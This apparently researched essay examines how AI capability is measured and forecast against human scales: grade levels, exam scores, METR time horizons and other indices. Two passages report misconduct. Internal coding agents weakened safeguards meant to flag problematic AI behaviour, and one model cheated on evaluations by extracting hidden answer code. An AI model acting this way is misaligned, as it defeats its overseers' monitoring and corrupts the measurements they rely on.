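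| University of Tokyo exam, out of 550 | ChatGPT | Best successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 503 | 453 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 452 | 434 |

LifePrompt also tested ChatGPT on Kyoto University's exams for law and medicine, where it again beat the best successful applicants.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that the company worked with Kawaijuku, which runs entrance-exam prep schools. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Thinking), Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Google's model also beat the best applicant to the medical track, the university's most competitive.

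Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) notes that students had sat the exams only that spring, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the scores. The marking is more open to doubt, because LifePrompt ran the test, not the university. A stricter marker could plausibly have removed the 18-point lead in the humanities, but much less plausibly the 50-point lead in the sciences.

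In LifePrompt's tests, AI passed the exam four or five years after the project's deadline. People who decided in 2016 that AI could not pass by 2021 seem to have been right. But one project's failure was weak evidence of how long AI would keep failing the exam, because the systems that eventually passed were very different from those of 2016. Even in 2024, the current system's failure was a poor guide to results two years later.

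### The direction and size of the errors

Since 2021, most of the forecasts described here have been too low. The largest miss was 38 points, on MATH, and the two on MMLU were 10 and 14 points. Underestimates have continued in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. By early March the forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.

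This is weaker evidence of a general bias than the number of misses suggests. Minerva's jump on MATH explains several of them, so they are not independent. People also tend to commission forecasts on new tests that AI still does badly on, where scores have much more room to rise than to fall. And the Todai Robot project shows that forecasts can be years too optimistic. A forecaster who added 20 points to every estimate would have done badly on the altered images and on MATH in 2023.

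The safer lesson is that the ranges were too narrow. Steinhardt thinks most inexperienced forecasters underestimate how wide a range has to be to contain the result 95% of the time. His own 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 97.5%, while the superforecasters' was lower, even after they had learned of Minerva. A wide range of scores, or of years in which AI might reach a given score, is less impressive than a single number but much more likely to be right if scores jump.

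Forecasts of school-test scores will probably look better from now on, even if forecasters don't improve. When the best systems already score 97%, a forecaster who predicts 98% for next year is unlikely to be off by more than a few points. Forecasts for MATH missed by so much partly because the score had so far to rise. To tell whether forecasters have improved, researchers will need to score them on tests that the best systems still mostly fail.

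### Right about the score, wrong about the reason

A forecaster can predict a score correctly without understanding how AI will reach it, as the OECD's panel shows. Its experts discussed three ways to build a system for the numeracy test. One of the optimists suggested training a separate program for each type of question, plus another to sort the questions. An expert with middling ratings proposed combining parts for language, images and problem solving. Some of the pessimists thought the test would require a single system that had learned from text and images together and could handle many kinds of task, and they gave low ratings because such systems were still at an early stage.

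The AI systems that now do well on school exams are much closer to what the pessimists proposed. The version of Claude that got full marks on the Korean questions answered both English and mathematics questions, reading the mathematics from images of the pages. The optimists' high ratings therefore look more accurate today than the reasoning behind them. The pessimists were right about what kind of system was needed, but it arrived sooner than they expected.

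How a system reaches a score affects what else it can do. A set of programs built only for PIAAC would have been useless for anything else, as the experts said. A general system with the same score can also write letters and computer code. Someone who read only the forecast of 100% could not have known which kind of system to prepare for.

The OECD also used the scores to estimate how many workers AI might affect. In 2021 the experts rated AI above the typical Level 3 adult in literacy. The OECD found that 59% of workers used literacy daily at work and were at Level 3 or below, and concluded that AI could affect that part of their jobs. By the same reasoning, a perfect score would raise the figure to 70%, the share of all workers who use literacy daily at work. But both figures come from surveys of people, and the 70% would be the same even if AI could do none of their work.

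*Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the closing chapter of the OECD's report, warns that an AI's PIAAC score doesn't mean it can handle everyday reading and math as flexibly as an adult with the same score. It adds that the effect on jobs also depends on costs, regulation and whether people accept the technology. The forecast included none of these factors, so even a perfect score in 2026 would not test the predictions about work.

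Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who were equally good at predicting the next few years disagreed widely about where AI was heading after that. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, including risks from AI, and found almost no correlation. The short-term questions covered much more than AI, so they are a rough test of skill at forecasting it.

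## What a jump of several grade levels would imply

The forecasts described so far were of scores on particular tests, but the best-known forecast made in school levels doesn't use a test. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that AI had gone from preschooler to "smart high-schooler" in four years. He expected a second jump of the same size by the end of 2027 and thought it could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

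### The argument in steps

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins by comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. GPT-2 could sometimes write a plausible paragraph, but when asked for its ten favorite animals, it numbered them from one to five and then went back to three. GPT-3 could write basic poetry and do very simple arithmetic. GPT-4 could write and debug code, and it beat most high-school students on the SAT and on AP exams, which test college-level material.

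Aschenbrenner then asks what produced this progress, and measures the gains in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. One source is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, he puts GPT-4's training compute at 3,000 to 10,000 times GPT-2's, an increase of about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Another source is algorithmic efficiency. If a better method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, he counts that as a tenfold increase in compute. He estimates that these gains add one to two orders of magnitude, for a total increase of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in "effective compute".

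He adds a third source, which he calls "unhobbling" and doesn't try to count exactly. It covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it reason step by step or giving it tools. His best example comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. On METR's tasks, the basic version of GPT-4 scored 5%. OpenAI's released version, which had further training, scored 20%, and later training, tools and supporting software raised the score to nearly 40%.

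The forecast extends these trends. Compute and efficiency had each been growing about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. At that rate, it would grow by nearly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, within a range of three to six. The first jump came with a similar increase, so he expected a second one as large, probably to models that could "outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field". He put the pace at about three times that of child development. A four-year-old who developed that fast would be like a 16-year-old after four years and a 28-year-old after eight.

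Outsiders can estimate the quantities in the argument about compute and efficiency. For example, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, which is almost exactly the half order of magnitude Aschenbrenner assumed for efficiency. The argument is weak where he then converts orders of magnitude into school years, because nobody has measured that conversion.

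Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed" but thought it informative. He also wrote that the uncertainty was large, partly because developers might run out of text to train their models on.

### Two insiders, two sets of grades

Company leaders have used similar labels without the arithmetic. Here are Sam Altman's, from the launch of GPT-5, beside Aschenbrenner's:

| Model | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Altman, August 2025 |
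|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | No label |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary schooler | High-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-schooler | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Not yet released | Expert with a PhD |

Altman and Aschenbrenner had both worked at the company that made these models, yet they assigned GPT-3 different grade levels. Suppose Aschenbrenner's elementary schooler is 8 and his smart high-schooler is 17, while Altman's high-school student is 16 and his college student is 20. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is then nine years by Aschenbrenner's labels and four by Altman's. A forecast of another jump of the same size would be more than twice as large with Aschenbrenner's labels as with Altman's. Altman's November 2026 comparison, with top scientists, doesn't fit on a scale of school years.

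Aschenbrenner's labels also rest on different kinds of evidence. For GPT-2, he asked what would have been impressive from a preschooler, and one of his examples was the best of ten attempts. A preschooler who wrote even a shaky paragraph about the American Civil War would be a prodigy, but losing count after five would be ordinary. For GPT-4, he relied heavily on its rank among students on real exams. An impression of a model's best work and a rank on the SAT are not on the same scale, so the distance between them has no definite size that a second jump could match.

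### How large is a jump of four grades?

A forecaster could avoid that problem by using one test throughout, but the size of a grade would still vary. These are the yearly reading gains that Bloom and colleagues measured for American students, added up over two stretches of four grades:

| Stretch | Yearly gains, in standard deviations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten to grade 4 | 1.52 + 0.97 + 0.60 + 0.36 | 3.45 |
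| Grade 8 to grade 12 | 0.24 + 0.19 + 0.19 + 0.06 | 0.68 |

The early stretch is about five times as large as the later one. In math, the totals are 3.58 and 0.62, a ratio of nearly six. These ratios are as rough as the yearly gains.

A forecast that AI will rise four grade levels could describe a gain of 0.68 standard deviations or one of 3.45, depending on the starting grade. If scores follow a bell curve, an average eighth-grader who gained 0.68 standard deviations overnight would move from the 50th percentile of the grade to about the 75th. An average kindergartner who gained 3.45 would outscore all but about three in 10,000 kindergartners.

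By the same figures, "another jump of the same size" could mean very different things. Reading gains from kindergarten to grade 12 add up to 5.34 standard deviations, and students make more than half of that progress by the end of third grade. A second gain of 5.34 standard deviations would take the average twelfth-grader to a score that only about one twelfth-grader in 20 million would reach if scores followed a bell curve, and no school test can measure a score that high. At the rate reading improves between eleventh and twelfth grade, that gain would take about 90 years. If the jump instead means 12 more years of growing up, it would take an 18-year-old to age 30.

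A steadily improving AI system can also seem to speed up when we express its progress in grades. In an invented example, the typical student answers 10% of the questions on a very long test correctly in first grade, 20% in second, 40% in sixth and 60% in twelfth. An AI system starts at 10% and gains 0.81 logits a year, which multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 2.25.

| | Score | Grade level | Grades gained that year |
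|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 1 | |
| After one year | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| After two years | 36% | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| After three years | 56% | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| After four years | 74% | Above 12 | Can't be stated |

The system improved by the same amount in logits every year, but a reader who saw only the grades would think that progress had become five times as fast. The same gain that took this system from grade 1 to grade 2 would take another system from the sixth-grade level (40%) to the twelfth-grade level (60%) within a year.

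In the fourth year, the system's score of 74% is above the typical score for every grade, so it is off the scale. The forecaster could extend the line to get a grade level of 16.7, near the end of college, but no college students took the test. Grade-level forecasts are therefore most dramatic just below the top of the scale, above which grade levels have no meaning.

### Why "PhD-level" has no norm table behind it

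People often call AI "PhD-level" once school grades no longer go high enough. One common basis for the label is GPQA, the test of very hard biology, chemistry and physics questions. In 2024 Aschenbrenner reported that people with PhDs in the relevant field got about 80% right, while people with PhDs in other sciences did barely better than guessing, even after half an hour or more with Google. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got about 60% when researchers had it try each question 32 times and took its most common answer. Aschenbrenner expected AI to master the test within "the next generation or two" of models.

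He was right that models would master the test. All six models in the *Kimi K3* comparison scored between 91% and 94% on GPQA Diamond, the subset used to test Claude 3 Opus. It is useful to know that these models answer such questions better than experts do, and we can report that without assigning the models a level of schooling.

"PhD-level" also suggests that the models have reached a known stage of human development. GPQA has no equivalent of a publisher's norm table, which would need typical scores for first-year doctoral students, new PhDs and scientists ten years into a career, all from representative samples. Without these scores, nobody can say whether 94% is two years beyond a PhD or 20, or whether scores on such questions keep rising after graduate school.

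Sources also disagree on the expert score. Aschenbrenner put it at about 80%, while Romero and colleagues put the expert average at about 70%. The difference probably comes from which experts took part and which questions they answered. A model that scored 75% would be below PhD level by Aschenbrenner's figure but above it by Romero and colleagues' figure.

Both figures also combine the scores of many people, each answering questions in their own field. Suppose a physicist with a PhD took the whole test, with a third of the questions in physics, and got 80% of those right and 30% of the rest. The physicist would score 47% overall. Claude 3 Opus scored 60% in 2024, which was already well beyond PhD level if the standard is that physicist, but well short of it if the standard is a team with an expert in each field.

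A student earns a PhD by finding a question that nobody has answered, working on it for years, and explaining and defending the result. Every question on GPQA has a known answer, and a test-taker can finish each one in a sitting. A high score is good evidence of scientific knowledge and reasoning, but researchers would have to test a model on research projects to learn whether it can carry one out.

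### What the critics said

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, disputed the starting point of Aschenbrenner's forecast. If GPT-4 were as smart as a bright high-schooler, Kannegieter argued, models would already be doing far more of the jobs high-schoolers can do. A teenager can learn to drive, and won't invent court cases for a legal brief or suggest thickening pizza sauce with glue. But a typical teenager can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. Kannegieter concluded that putting human and machine intelligence on the same axis obscures these differences.

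This objection applies however good the models are. A system could improve enormously and still have no single grade level if it kept an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven, better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others, but he thought unhobbling would fix most of the gaps.

Much of the rest of Kannegieter's case is now out of date. Kannegieter argued that language models can't reason, citing a best score of 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%, and noted that GPT-4 never scored above 10% on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. Those results described the models of mid-2024. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Assuming that the limits of 2024 would last would have been a bigger mistake than taking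 Aschenbrenner's grades literally.

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* is mostly sympathetic to Aschenbrenner. It mainly objects that he, like many computer scientists, narrows general intelligence to success on measures such as AP exams. This criticism is fair to the label he gave GPT-4, which depends heavily on exams, but less fair to his forecast, which describes a kind of work rather than a score. However, he moves from the label to the forecast, and an exam result is strong evidence about the next exam but much weaker evidence about a job.

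Some readers objected in online forums that the comparison leaves out a preschooler's most important trait, the ability to learn. A preschooler becomes a high-schooler with time and ordinary schooling, whereas OpenAI had to build a new model for each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so Aschenbrenner's line connects separate systems. The next stage depends on engineers finding further improvements and investors paying for them, though the comparison to a growing child makes it seem natural.

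Another objection was that defenders of the label can blame any failure on "hobbling". If GPT-4 can't do something that every high-schooler can, they can answer that it has the ability but can't yet use it. The forecast is easier to check than the label, because Aschenbrenner described what the unhobbled system would do. He expected something like a remote employee, able to use a computer, learn how a company works and complete projects independently over several weeks.

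The best defense of the analogy is that it helped people understand something true that they might otherwise have missed. Few readers have a feel for five orders of magnitude of effective compute, but everyone knows how much a preschooler differs from a high-school student. In mid-2024, more than a year after GPT-4 came out, some commentators thought AI progress had stalled. Readers who remembered only that another very large improvement might come by 2027 had learned the most important point.

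Aschenbrenner could also point to skeptics who had been proved wrong. In January 2023, after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. This is a good reason to take rapid improvement on exams seriously, but it doesn't show how many school years lie between a D and an A.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of the argument

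Aschenbrenner's forecast still has a year to run, but the results of 2026 already support its central claim that AI would keep improving very quickly. The most striking is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found the proof with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed that all the steps were valid.

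On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Their result was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

No doctoral program expects a student to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so "PhD-level" understates what Claude contributed. School tests could not have shown this, because an excellent student could also have earned full marks on the Korean mathematics questions, as Claude did.

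But the proof doesn't show that Claude could have done the work alone, because an expert was deciding where to look. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is a remarkable contribution to a joint project.

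The proof also lacks an explanation that other people can follow, which examiners require of every doctoral student. Alberto Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge himself called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The work falls short of the standard for a PhD in this respect but is far above it in another, and averaging the two into a single level would hide that difference.

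Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the proof marks the beginning of superintelligence. The proof is much better evidence of that than any exam score, because nobody knew the answer in advance. But this evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed proof. In most other work, checking an answer takes longer and involves more judgment.

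### The same agents at different tasks

The closest thing to a direct test of Aschenbrenner's forecast is how well AI does the work of AI researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures this inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using a computer. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that they completed without human help:

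| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

The gap between watching a training run and writing code for running models is about 2.4 logits. On tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI's agents had gained about 1.05 logits in seven months. At that pace, the gap equals about 16 months of progress. If AI developed at three school years per calendar year, the agents would be four grades further along at watching a training run than at writing the code, so a single grade level for "AI research" would be wrong about at least one of them.

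The improvement since March is impressive, but its size is uncertain because, as OpenAI warned, its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, success would have risen even without a better model, whereas if they started giving agents harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

With that caution, the figures allow a rough check on the date. If the agents kept gaining at the same pace in logits for another 14 months, they would complete about 87% of the tasks in both rows by the end of 2027. This estimate extends a line through only two points, a method that has failed badly for AI before. Even if the trend held, these tasks take a person at most a working day, while Aschenbrenner's remote employee could work alone for weeks. His forecast is plausible on this evidence, but it has not yet come true.

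### What follows from a forecast of several grades

A well-founded forecast that AI will rise from grade 6 to grade 10 on a test implies higher scores on that test and similar ones. It also implies that AI will become more useful for tasks that resemble the questions, such as helping a student with homework. The forecast is most trustworthy if the test has a real vertical scale and the systems are still well below its ceiling. The strongest systems already score near the maximum on school exams, so for them a forecast of four more grades doesn't predict any particular result.

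Long projects need separate evidence because small errors add up. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | Practically none |
| 60% | About 1 in 27,000 |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

On the invented test above, a system that goes from 20% to 60% rises from grade 2 to grade 12 but still almost never finishes the project. Going from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of success, but it wouldn't register in grades because both scores are above the twelfth-grade level. Real systems can sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which makes long projects easier than this example suggests. An ordinary exam doesn't measure that skill either, so researchers have to test long tasks directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,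 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

It is also hard to predict the effect on jobs from a jump in grade levels. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, yet the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. According to EconoTimes, when OpenAI asked researchers to imagine losing their coding agents, the median respondent was willing to give up 40% of their team's staff to keep them. Agents can be very valuable if someone can easily check their work and discard the failures. In a job where each failure does serious harm, even a much higher success rate might not be enough. Aschenbrenner himself expected regulation and social choices to slow the use of AI in medicine and law, even if the systems were capable.

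Whether people can leave a system to work alone depends on its conduct as well as its ability. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior by AI. Good exam results would not reassure an employer who caught a new graduate doing this. A forecast of higher scores is no reason to expect better conduct, and a more capable system that behaves this way could do more damage.

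Predicted dates for general ability are the least secure conclusion. Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Kannegieter cites a survey in which AI researchers, on average, put a 50% chance on automating complex work such as their own by 2060, and on automating all human labor only after 2100. These dates are decades apart, although everyone involved had access to much the same test scores. They disagreed about what the scores implied about AI's ability to do work, how quickly the remaining obstacles would be overcome, and what counts as general ability. A more accurate grade level for GPT-4 would not have settled these disagreements.

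## Other scales that compare AI with people

Several research groups use units other than the school year. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Romero and colleagues rate a question by the share of the world's population who could answer it, and the OECD rates AI on five-level scales of human abilities. All but Epoch's index are human-referenced scales, which define their units by what people can do.

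| Scale | Unit | What gives the unit its meaning | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Hours | How long a task takes skilled people | About a work week (November 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Index points | The results of other AI models | 166 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Romero and colleagues' levels | Levels from 0 upward | The share of all people who would succeed | None for any AI system |
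| OECD indicators | Levels 1 to 5 | Written descriptions of human abilities | Between 2 and 3 (systems up to the end of 2024) |

### METR's time horizon

A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long the system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

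METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the same tasks as the AI, usually with the same instructions. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, an average suited to ratios (for times of one hour and four hours, it is two hours). Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve much like the Rasch model's, with the logarithm of human time in place of the question's difficulty:

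log odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the log odds are zero.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The increase from 4 minutes to a 40-hour work week is 600-fold. Aschenbrenner had called GPT-4 a smart high-schooler, so a scale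 of school grades would have had almost no room to show this progress.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's summary that the best public models in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. The second horizon is three halvings shorter than the first, so the models' success rate rose by about 0.46 logits each time the task length halved. If the same slope applies to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be five hours. Its 95% horizon, which would matter more to an employer who needs work done correctly 19 times out of 20, would be about half an hour.

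### Where the time horizon is least reliable

Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR has few of them. When METR (2026) released the 228-task version of its test in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The test has a ceiling, as school exams do, though a higher one. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on what the model could do.

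Cheating also distorts measurements of the longest time horizons. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model tested under the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat.

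In November Kinniment and colleagues extended the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A horizon of a work week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer, and a model may fall short on a much shorter task that has no such answer.

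Equal multiples of time don't always represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Grade levels are also uneven, but with time horizons researchers can find where the unevenness lies because they have an independent measure of each task's length. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their horizons, the chart looked almost identical to METR's, so the unevenness hardly changes the overall trend of rapid growth.

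The growth rate is also more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed workers were systematically too fast or too slow.

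The most disputed point is how far these time horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to extrapolate the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but OpenAI's figures support the general point that horizons are much shorter on internal work. Fitting a line to the logits of OpenAI's agents' October success rates on research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, not a week.

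METR's explanations account for part of this difference. Its contractors come to a task with little background, like a new hire, so they need longer than an employee who knows the project. Its tasks are also self-contained and mostly scored automatically, and METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Measuring the horizon for another kind of work requires new data on how long people take, and *BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes the method for tying every benchmark to its own human study. The paper proposes predicting these times from AI results instead. That would be cheaper, but the estimated times would then depend partly on the AI systems they are meant to measure.

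### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch's index comes from a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Like METR's method, it uses item response theory, but it doesn't tie ability to anything outside the benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes its unit harder to interpret.

Such an index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy benchmark and model B gets 90%, which puts B 2.2 logits above A. On a hard benchmark, B gets 20% and a newer model, C, gets 60%, which puts C 1.8 logits above B. Adding the two differences places C 4.0 logits above A, if the questions within each benchmark are equally hard and both benchmarks measure the same ability.

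The index links two benchmarks through models that have taken both, much as a vertical scale links school grades through shared questions. Unlike grade levels, the index can still measure the best models after they reach the ceiling of the old benchmarks, because researchers can add a harder one.

Assuming a single ability is as questionable here as it is for third-grade arithmetic and eighth-grade algebra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch also calculates separate indexes by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in math but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

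GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 places it above other models. The scale has no human norm group, so the score doesn't show whether an expert or a teenager would score 100 or 200. Romero and colleagues object that a population of models is a very volatile reference point because AI changes so fast.

Researchers already use the index to measure the speed of progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also depends on an assumption in the statistical model that a point near the top of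 the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. Schulz and Nicewander raised the same difficulty about every scale of student growth.

### Levels based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues start from the share of all living people, p, who would answer a question correctly. They turn it into a level, L, with a logarithm:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base, B, of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 3% can answer is at level 1.5, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. The scale has no top grade, and its reference group doesn't depend on who happened to sit an exam. (An older rule, which Romero and colleagues still use in one step of their work, adds half a level, so a forecast on this scale has to state its formula.)

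Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate p. They took text-only questions from five sources: the school tests PISA and TIMSS, a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a test written for AI that 189 people also took. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds correctly answered a PISA question about a man's walking speed. The language model received the question, its answer, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and had to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. An estimate of 5% would put the question at level 1.3.

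To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger test-takers, and asked for the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA and 12 to 16 on TIMSS. For TIMSS, assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup would have given an error of about 13 points and ranked the questions better, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.53 to 0.71 for the language models. The method is therefore least accurate on TIMSS, one of the school tests that a grade-level comparison would need.

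Errors of this size matter most for hard questions. If a language model estimates that 10% of people would succeed and is off by ten percentage points, the true share could be 20%, which is level 0.7, or close to zero, where the level rises without limit. The validation also can't confirm the estimates for the whole world, because the samples consisted of people who had taken these tests.

The size of a level also differs between abilities. Language models also used written descriptions of each level to rate how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and Romero and colleagues estimated a separate base for most of them. Moving up one level cuts the share of people who succeed to about a fifth for knowledge and to about a thirty-second for volume, which reflects how long a task takes. For spatial reasoning, the share falls only to four-fifths of what it was.

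Romero and colleagues list as a contribution the finding that AI's level relative to people is higher in knowledge than in other abilities. This fits the evidence that models do better on exams than on simple visual tasks. But the paper's results concern the scales and include no levels for AI systems, so the size of the difference remains unknown.

Using the whole world's population as the norm group also changes what "human level" means. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so AI can pass its average more easily than the average of healthy, educated adults. They respond that the choice of population only sets the scale's units. Researchers can place 15-year-olds, doctors or an AI system on the same scale and compare them.

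### The OECD's nine abilities

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, rely on written descriptions instead of a statistical model. Three of the nine scales concern the physical world: vision, the manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, memory and knowledge, and critical thinking together with metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). Each scale has five levels, and the highest represents full human equivalence. More than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. The OECD placed the AI systems of that time between levels 2 and 3 across the scales.

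To reach a level, AI must perform the abilities described there "accurately and consistently", which is a much stricter standard than succeeding half the time. A system that reads a clock correctly half the time would get partial credit on most tests but wouldn't meet this standard.

Nine separate ratings can show uneven abilities that a single grade label hides. But the ratings are coarse, so a system could improve a great deal within level 3 without its rating changing. The step from 2 to 3 is also not necessarily the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The ratings depend on experts' judgment of the evidence, as did the OECD's earlier forecasts for its adult skills test. The OECD released the ratings as a beta version and planned a full version with a system for regular updates. Ratings of systems from 2024 are a poor guide to the abilities of systems in late 2026.

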